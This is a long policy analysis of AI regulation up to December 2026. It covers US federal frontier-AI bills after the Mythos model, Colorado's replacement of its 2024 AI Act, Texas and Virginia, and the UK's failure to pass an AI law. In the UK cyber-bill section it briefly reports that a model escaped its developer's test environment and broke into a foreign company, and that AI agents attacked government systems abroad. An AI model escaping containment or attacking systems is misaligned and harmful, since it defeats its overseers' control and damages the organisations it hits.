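In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would preempt "cumbersome" state ones. The following month Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House then considered a mandatory government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. Even a voluntary review was a large change for the administration, which had spent months "dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI" (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

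The effect on Congress was visible by June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's preemption clause applied only to state laws on the development of AI models. It would have covered the main provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not most rules on uses of AI, such as hiring.

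Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered a federal safety requirement in return. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, an idea Congress borrowed from state laws such as SB 53. The states had not changed their own laws to suit Congress.

Safety advocates still thought the draft's protections did not justify overriding state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", as ArcaMax reported. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for the most capable models, but harmful overall because of its preemption clause. Their objection is hard to answer because three years is a long time to freeze state rules in a field that changes within months.

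On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's core as the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after publishing the draft (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The act added independent audits to transparency and incident reporting. Its sponsors still promised to avoid a patchwork and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Competitiveness had been an argument against state laws a year earlier, and the sponsors now used it to argue for a federal safety law.

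Public alarm grew in September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

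### The position in December 2026

Congress now has three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

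| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Binding safety standards; government can block a release |
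| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

All three go further than the ban that Hochul removed from the RAISE Act, because they let a federal agency stop a release instead of leaving the decision to the developer. The administration has moved in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise its current approach to releases. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a requirement that opponents in New York and California defeated in 2025.

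Federal proposals began to get much stricter within weeks of the announcement of Mythos, so the model and the incidents that followed are the best explanation for that change. Preemption had already failed in July 2025, nine months before the announcement, because senators wanted to protect state laws on children, consumers and deepfakes. That coalition still exists, and Democrats, who unanimously opposed the moratorium in the Senate, will take control of Congress in January.

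Support for federal rules is still narrow. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. Obernolte, who wanted preemption in June, is not a formal sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two of them are still talking. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after passage.

None of the proposals would give companies the single rule they asked for. A large developer would answer to a federal regulator and still have to file reports with New York and California. Companies that want Congress to override state laws will probably have to propose federal duties at least as strong as the state ones.

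## Replacing a law before it takes effect: Colorado's AI Act

Colorado, like New York, rewrote its AI rules before any company had to obey them, but Colorado's rules were already law. In May 2024, it became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. It postponed that law, SB 24-205, and then replaced it in May 2026, seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, keeps most of the rights people had to learn about a decision and object to it, but drops the duties meant to prevent discrimination.

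### What the 2024 act required

The act applied to any AI system that makes a "consequential decision" about someone, or is a substantial factor in making one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines these as decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

Developers and deployers (organisations that use such a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a trait such as age, race or disability. Because the definition included impact, an employer could break the law by using a tool that screened out older applicants, even if nobody intended it to. The law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it met the act's more specific duties, though the attorney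 general could try to prove otherwise.

Developers had to tell customers how they had tested a system for bias and what they had done to reduce it. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to inform the attorney general and their customers. Deployers had to:

- run a risk-management programme based on a recognised framework
- assess each system's impact every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change
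- tell people before using AI in a decision about them
- explain the main reasons for an adverse decision, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they used a system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data.

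### Signed with reservations

The first version of the bill also required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to mark AI-generated content, but legislators removed both duties. The bill passed on 8 May 2024, four weeks after its introduction.

The act's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had written it with a Connecticut senator so that the two states would have the same rules. Connecticut's governor then threatened a veto. Polis's administration asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he went ahead alone, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) in The Sum & Substance, a news site run by the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Ruthie Barko of TechNet warned that Colorado could become an island of regulation. The attorney general's office worried instead that the bill had too few guardrails.

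Besides complaining about compliance and a patchwork of state laws, Polis objected to the act on legal grounds. Ray, Argento and colleagues (2024) report that he thought it departed from the usual approach to discrimination by holding companies to a negligence standard. In June 2024 he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised businesses that they would revise the law. Among other changes, they wanted to replace proactive disclosure with enforcement after the fact.

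### Two years without an agreement

A task force of legislators, companies and consumer advocates reported in February 2025 that its members firmly disagreed about several central provisions, including the duty of care. Rodriguez introduced a bill that April to narrow the act, then abandoned it in early May for lack of support. A late attempt to postpone the act failed too.

Polis called a special session in August, mainly to deal with the state budget. Rodriguez proposed a shorter law that could have made developers and deployers each liable for the full damages from a violation. Talks with technology companies broke down over that liability, and legislators agreed only to postpone the act to 30 June 2026.

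Polis then convened a working group, which published a new draft in March 2026 with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. According to Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, the draft replaced the governance duties with notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping. Colorado had postponed its duties while it waited for a political agreement, whereas the EU had postponed its own while it waited for technical standards.

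### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court. It argued that the 2024 act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated equal protection. In its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), xAI called the act "an effort to embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems.

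That claim is hard to reconcile with the act's scope. The act applied to Grok only if someone used it to help make a consequential decision, such as choosing tenants, so it did not cover Grok's answers to ordinary political questions. The equal protection claim was stronger. The act exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so xAI could argue that Colorado was permitting one kind of discrimination while punishing another.

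The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to the law firm Proskauer (2026), this appears to have been the first federal attempt to overturn a state AI law since Trump's executive order of December 2025. The department argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparities would push companies to adjust results by race and sex. Defenders of the act could reply that it covered only "unlawful" disparities, and that existing law already required employers to avoid some unintended ones. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) added that American success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation, but its legal claim did not rest on that argument.

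Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and the court approved the pause on 27 April. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), also covers any replacement law passed that session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. Weiser may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling.

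The rules are due by 1 January 2027, so xAI could file as late as 29 January, and the ruling might take months. The order names no particular company, so it seems to protect all of them. Unless the court changes the order, the attorney general can never penalize an employer for ignoring the new law in January, and nobody else can enforce the law's duties.

### The two laws compared

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, four days after the order. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The table is based on the final text in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

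| Provision | SB 24-205, 2024 | SB 26-189, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None; existing discrimination law applies | Lost |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | None | Lost |
| Reports of discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None | Lost |
| Developers' documentation | Includes bias tests and steps to reduce bias | Uses, types of training data, known limits and instructions | Weaker |
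| Notice before a decision | Normally given directly to the person | A prominent public notice is enough | Weaker |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons; no deadline | The tool's role, within 30 days; its name and developer on request | Mixed |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | Largely kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the tool | Mixed |
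| Technology covered | Systems that infer how to produce their output | Most computation on personal data that guides a decision | Wider |
| Influence on the decision | Output helps to make the decision and could change it | Output is more than a trivial factor and does affect the outcome | Narrower |
| Health care | Limited exception | Most providers exempt, except as employers | Weaker |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; until 2030, usually 60 days to fix a violation first | Weaker |
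| Contracts that shift liability | No rule | Void if they cover a company's own discrimination | Stronger |

The new law gives applicants some useful rights. Suppose a company with 400 employees rejects a 58-year-old after its software ranks her poorly. She can find out which product ranked her, correct a wrong employment date and usually have a trained person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the software's output, a stricter standard than the 2024 act set.

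But she and the reviewer may not be able to see that the software tends to give older applicants low scores, because that pattern shows up only across many applicants. The 2024 act would have required the company to do an assessment every year and report any discrimination it found to the state. The company no longer has to look for such a pattern. She can still sue under existing discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect a pattern and then find evidence of it.

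If she does sue, the new rule on contracts could help. Software vendors often have customers promise to cover the vendor's legal costs. SB 26-189 voids such a promise if it would cover the vendor's own part in unlawful discrimination, which gives vendors more reason to test their products. The law also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, and it creates no new right to collect the full amount from either one. That settled, largely in the developers' favour, the dispute that had ended the talks in August 2025.

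Despite the campaign on behalf of small firms, the new law's main savings go to developers and larger deployers. The original act already exempted many small firms from the programme and assessments, and the new law has no exemption based on size.

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two fifths of a full-time position, so the department will probably depend on complaints from people who have read their notices.

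### How both sides judged the result

After the lopsided votes, the dispute moved to the rules that Weiser's office must write. The office published a first draft in August 2026 and a revised one in October. Under the revised draft, the office would presume that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the tool's output and reached a result consistent with it. A company could rebut that presumption by showing that someone had independently reviewed substantial information.

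Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter might agree with the software for good reasons of her own. But the company has the records of how she decided and the rejected applicant doesn't, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company.

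Crenshaw also wanted companies to have at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final, and complained that the state had not published an estimate of the rules' cost. The office had said only that it would initially concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw correctly called that promise non-binding, but the court order in the xAI case already gives companies a binding pause.

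Consumer groups thought the draft rules were too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the proposals a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified in October that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Although both sides were judging the draft rules, their complaints suggest how they saw the exchange. Businesses had escaped the assessments and were now trying to limit the disclosures, while consumer groups had to defend the disclosures as the main protection left.

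The new law is narrower but still matters in practice, writes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals in *A view from DC* (2026). It covers tools that merely assist a decision, whereas California's new privacy rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human judgement.

### Why the duty of care went

Four explanations are available, and they account for different parts of the change.

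The governor's working group proposed switching from prevention to disclosure at least three weeks before the lawsuit, so the suit did not cause that change. It did lead to the pause in enforcement, and it may also have hurried legislators who until then had agreed on little except delay. SB 26-189 omits the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption that xAI and the Justice Department attacked, but both were unnecessary without the duty of care.

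Federal pressure also came too late to explain the initial push for revision. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the law, and he, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised to revise it eighteen months before Trump's executive order singled it out in December 2025. The order and the Justice Department's intervention made keeping the old law riskier, which could have won some votes for replacing it.

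Complaints about unclear duties explain some of the new definitions, but not the removal of the impact assessments. The 2024 act listed the seven things an assessment had to contain, so legislators could have clarified the vague duties and kept the assessments.

The remaining explanation is competitiveness, which was argued in terms of both relocation and compliance cost. Technology groups warned that entrepreneurs would avoid Colorado, but the 2024 act, like SB 1047, applied to any company doing business in the state. The new law has a similar reach and even protects people outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there. If legislators had mainly feared relocation, they would have had more reason to narrow that reach. The argument about compliance cost fits the changes much better. Polis made it in his signing letter, he convened the group that wrote the replacement, and the replacement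 dropped the most expensive duties. He also objected to the negligence standard, which was a separate legal reason to drop the duty of care, so cost doesn't fully explain that deletion.

### Virginia and Texas

Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, HB 2094, in February 2025. It was narrower than Colorado's act, covering a system only if its output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. He said it would harm job creation, business investment and access to new technology, and would burden start-ups without large legal departments. He also argued that existing laws dealt with discrimination and privacy. Because Youngkin gave competitiveness as his main reason in an official document, the evidence for its influence is more direct in Virginia than in Colorado.

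Texas narrowed its bill before it reached the governor. In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, also a Republican, proposed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which included a duty of care and impact assessments like Colorado's. After technology companies and free-market groups objected, he introduced a much lighter version in March 2025, presenting it as a balance between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

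TRAIGA bans AI systems made or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. It also bans systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime. Companies can test products in a programme with relaxed rules. The law's disclosure duties fall mainly on government agencies and health-care providers, so TRAIGA does not require a Texas employer to tell an applicant that it used ranking software in rejecting her. Colorado employers will have to give notice from January.

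## Holding back legislation: the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Labour government promised an AI bill in 2024 and never introduced it. Members of Parliament had nothing to amend or vote on, and ministers could put the bill off each year without rejecting it. Much of the evidence about their reasons comes from anonymous sources, unlike in Virginia, where the governor vetoed an AI bill that the legislature had passed, leaving both the text and his reasons on record. In December 2026, however, a British cabinet minister openly made a competitiveness argument against a new law.

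### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper (a statement of policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. The principles had no legal force. The government argued that new legal requirements on businesses could hold back innovation, but it left open the possibility of a later law requiring regulators to take account of the principles.

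Sunak went further on the most capable models, but still without legislation. In November 2023 he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the institute now called AISI. Nover writes in *From Sunak to Starmer* that Sunak preferred a voluntary agreement with companies and other governments over an AI law.

MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee broadly agreed with him. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2024, they said the sector-by-sector approach was right. But according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they also worried that AISI, which had no powers of compulsion, might have trouble getting models to test before release.

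### A promise and a short bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In the King's Speech that month, the new government made a more tentative commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

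Ministors had planned to announce an AI bill in that speech but withdrew it at the last minute without giving a reason. Nover quotes a technology executive who suspected that they "didn't want to upset their growth narrative". Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought that limits on the number of bills per department might have played a part, and that AI was a lower priority. Both explanations could be true, since a government that puts growth first will probably give low priority to a bill that technology companies dislike.

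The short bill would have required companies to submit large language models to AISI for testing, according to Tech Monitor, which cites The Guardian. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* that a draft was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024. Neither the draft nor a consultation the government had promised for late 2025 appeared.

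### The postponement in 2025

In June 2025 the government delayed the bill by at least a year. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he wanted a more comprehensive bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. According to Tech Monitor, the government also delayed the bill to align its rules with those of the United States and to avoid deterring AI companies from expanding in Britain.

The government really was in a standoff with the House of Lords over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out, and musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were campaigning against the idea. A government source said that ministers could use the larger AI bill "to find a solution on copyright". The dispute explains why ministers wanted a longer bill, but it is a weak reason for abandoning the short one, since AISI could have tested models before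 anyone settled what developers owed to musicians. It also doesn't explain why, a year later, the government announced no AI bill of any length.

Alignment with the United States fits the timing better. The Trump administration opposed strict AI rules, and in 2025 American developers had no federal duty to submit their models for testing, so alignment meant imposing no such duty in Britain. The evidence for this motive is second-hand. If it was the reason in 2025, it is a much weaker one now, because Washington has moved towards outside audits and powers to block dangerous models, and a British law on testing would bring the two countries' policies closer together.

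### A bill for growth instead

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. This would let businesses in any part of the economy test new products in "sandboxes", supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned the House of Lords that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently disapply the law in question after a successful trial. The government had not yet published the bill's text when he spoke, so it was too early to say which safety rules were at risk.

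Baroness Lloyd, the minister responding in a Lords debate on 4 June, had to defend the government's failure to introduce an AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that AI has so many applications that the government should mostly regulate it "at the point of use", through regulators who know their sectors. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked her why the government had changed its mind since 2024, she repeated her answer.

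That answer doesn't explain the change, because AI was already a general-purpose technology in 2024, when Labour promised rules for the developers of models rather than their users. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, objected that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed risks that begin during development. A medicines regulator has no authority over model development.

Lloyd agreed that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off", so she did not rely on competitiveness, but others in the debate did. Lord Young, a Conservative, said that Britain was third in the world in AI and that heavy regulation would put it at a disadvantage. He also feared that red tape would favour large companies over "scrappy upstarts". The red tape objection was weak against Labour's original plan, which covered only a handful of the largest developers. Lord Black, who chairs a trade body for news publishers, had argued the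 opposite earlier in the debate. Google had just agreed to give publishers more control over their content after Britain's competition regulator introduced binding rules on search, and he took this as proof that big technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate regulation.

Shortage of parliamentary time is the least convincing of the proposed reasons by this point, because the government could find time for technology bills when it wanted them. It introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a long and technical measure, in November 2025 and carried it over into the new session the following May.

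### The turn in autumn 2026

Pressure to legislate grew over the summer, as AI agents built by American companies attacked the systems of government bodies abroad. Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

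Andy Burnham, who had by then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, still had no plans for an AI bill. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not forbid training as such. Copyright law also does not make models trained abroad safer for people who use them in Britain.

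On 12 October the government announced several measures, which Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, described to Parliament:

- more use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government software, after two pilots had dealt with 1,352 of them in 18 departments
- plans for how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm
- support for technology that could verify developers' claims about their models
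- possible changes to the cyber bill, including a way to identify and report near misses

Most of these measures prepare the government for problems with AI but require nothing of developers. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, though he had no legal power to stop them.

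### The clause in the cyber bill

The cyber bill, which was never meant to be an AI law, updates 2018 regulations on the security of essential services such as energy, health care and drinking water. According to a minister's speech to the Lords, reproduced by Westminster Brief, it also extends them to large data centres, companies that manage large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large firms that run other organisations' IT.

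Opposition and independent members had tried earlier to bring AI into the bill. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records an amendment that Ben Spencer, a Conservative, moved in February 2026. It would have required organisations reporting an incident to state whether it involved a new kind of failure by a machine-learning system, even if they had prevented the damage. Eight months later, the government said it was considering something similar, the reporting of near misses. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill covers, to find out whether the existing wording included chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

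The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment's stated purpose is to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Critics describe the amendment as much broader. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it gives the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse.

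Under the clause, a developer could count as a "critical supplier" to an essential service, and so come under the bill, if an energy company or data centre relies on its model. This would apply wherever the developer is based. For example, if a water company used an American model to control its pumps, the developer could face inspection and testing because a fault in the model might interrupt the water supply. The bill would apparently not cover a developer whose model no regulated organisation uses, even if that model were more dangerous. It could cover the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, even if the developer had never dealt with the water company. British officials would find it hard to enforce the bill against a firm in China with no British business.

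The same route limits the incidents that the clause is likely to cover. An AI agent that disrupts a hospital's network is an obvious case, but it is much less clear that a law on British essential services should cover a model that escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into a foreign company, as happened in the summer. The secondary legislation will have to specify which events count, who must report them and how quickly.

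Smith complained, fairly, that the government had introduced such a large power at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving perhaps a single day for scrutiny. The Commons had already finished with the bill on 16 June, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the Lords had completed their committee examination on 3 September. The Commons still has to accept any changes the Lords make before the bill can become law. Even then, developers will have few specific duties under the clause until ministers write the secondary legislation.

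The amendment is nonetheless evidence that competitiveness concerns don't always prevail. Smith argued against it on competitiveness grounds, saying that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and citing figures on models released late in the UK. The government went ahead anyway, apparently because the incidents had made AI safety a national security issue. It also did so in a way that avoided introducing an AI bill.

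### The committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for much more. The cross-party committee of eleven MPs, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, found ten gaps in the British framework. Laws in the EU and the United States already address most of them, at least partly.

| Gap in the United Kingdom | Nearest rule elsewhere |
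|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risks | California and New York define a catastrophe, but developers choose their own safeguards |
| No legal power to obtain models for testing | The European Commission can test a model |
| No independent check of safety claims | Illinois requires outside audits |
| Weak control over internal use, training and containment | California requires summaries of the risks from internal use |
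| No evidence of safety before release | The EU requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk |
| No compulsory incident reporting | The EU and California require it; New York will from January |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The European Commission can restrict or recall one |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can undo | The EU's open-source exemption leaves out models with systemic risk |
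| Inadequate liability and redress | EU law makes producers liable for some harms from defective software |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who work on serious risks |

The committee presented these rules as good for the economy. Using OECD estimates, it calculated that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. But it argued that businesses and the public will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It also hoped that Britain could sell its expertise in testing AI to the rest of the world.

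The argument is plausible, especially for cautious buyers. A hospital has more reason to adopt a system if someone independent has checked it and the hospital will hear about failures elsewhere. But the figures don't show how large this effect would be, because they are upper estimates of what AI could contribute in total, and the report's summary doesn't estimate how much of that depends on safety law. Opponents of regulation likewise rarely calculate how much investment a particular clause would drive away.

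### Reynolds, Byrne and the fear of losing access

The government would prefer to start with an international agreement. Burnham has said he will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and work towards a global code. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention, but wants it in addition to domestic law.

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a domestic law on 6 December. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He said that compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive and that no country could pass such a law alone. He thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Byrne replied that Parliament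 can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Byrne is right about Parliament's powers, but a developer can still avoid British terms by choosing not to sell in Britain, which was Reynolds's worry. The committee itself noted that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. Britain also has a much smaller market than the EU, which has imposed duties on the same companies. An international agreement would solve this problem, because developers could not escape a rule that applied in all their main markets, but it would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, which could take years.

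The fear is more convincing for some rules than for others. A power to block releases could delay a model in Britain while people elsewhere were already using it, and a developer might decide to launch in Britain last. Reynolds aimed his argument at compulsory testing, where it is weaker because the leading developers already let AISI test many of their models. If they do so willingly, a legal duty would add little burden and would be a strange reason to give up British customers. If they would leave rather than accept the duty, the voluntary arrangement is more fragile than ministers suggest.

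### What AISI gains and risks

The argument is stronger when it concerns AISI's own work. Constantin reports, citing The Guardian, that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. Developers may be more open with scientists who cannot punish them. If AISI's findings could lead to a fine, a developer's lawyers might want to approve every document and limit testing to what the law required.

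Voluntary access has so far given AISI a testing record that few regulators with formal powers can match. Lloyd told the Lords that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. In October its scientists were evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

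But AISI has no right to access the next model. In his October statement, Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to models before release, which suggests the access had been in some doubt. Britain had no AI law at the time that could have provoked anyone. An American export order had already blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models in June. Britain can therefore lose access without passing any law, which weakens the case for giving up legal powers to keep that access.

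AISI also cannot require a developer to act on its findings, so a company could release a model that AISI judged too dangerous to release. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

Another weakness is that AISI is a unit within government, so a future government could quickly change its purpose or close it. Tarassenko drafted a bill to make it an independent body with functions set out in law, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives some members' bills time for debate. His proposal would protect the institute without necessarily compelling any company to hand over a model. Fear of losing access is no reason to oppose a law that only protects the institute, so the government could adopt one while keeping Reynolds's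 position on testing.

### What was promised, dropped and enacted

The manifesto sentence that promised rules for the most powerful models also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the ban in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent. As in the EU, lawmakers found it easier to ban an obvious harm with identifiable victims than to impose duties on developers.

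| Promise or proposal | Result by early December 2026 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for the most powerful models | Dropped without a formal announcement | Competitiveness: growth, and alignment with the United States |
| Compulsory testing by AISI | Never introduced; testing remains voluntary | Fear of deterring companies in 2025; fear of losing access in 2026 |
| A wider bill covering safety and copyright | Never introduced | The unresolved copyright dispute, then low priority |
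| Ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes | Enacted in 2025 | Visible harm and little cost to developers |
| Powers over AI suppliers to essential services | Proposed in the cyber bill; details left to secondary legislation | Security incidents in 2026 |
| AISI | Kept, but without a legal basis of its own | Support from both main parties, and reliance on voluntary access |

The evidence that competitiveness stopped the original bill is moderately strong. Accounts from 2024 and 2025 point to growth and to fear of deterring companies, and Reynolds has made a related argument in public. His statement is direct evidence only of why the government opposes a law today, because he spoke more than two years after ministers first withdrew the bill. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, so its answer on the ten gaps is due in January 2027.

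## Did the predicted economic harm occur?

Many predictions of economic harm cannot be tested yet, because governments vetoed, replaced or postponed the rules before anyone had to obey them. A rule that never applied could not have raised compliance costs, so the lack of damage does not show that it would have been harmless. Firms may still have changed their plans because they expected the rule.

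| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Only effects of expecting it |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Replaced before it started | Only effects of expecting it |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Only effects of expecting them |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Began in August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Early effects on access to models |
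| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Early departures |
| EU data protection law | In effect since May 2018 | Effects on access, investment and innovation |

### Access to models

The best evidence concerns access to AI models, which Reynolds fears Britain would lose if it passed an AI law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's release in the EU and the UK with its release in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or absence.

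The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the study's total of 68 apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. The researchers tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 cases. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, which leaves three without a clear explanation.

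Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Britain kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU. The researchers think the EU had more delays than Britain because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, regulators could prevent some delays by publishing guidance sooner, without weakening the law.

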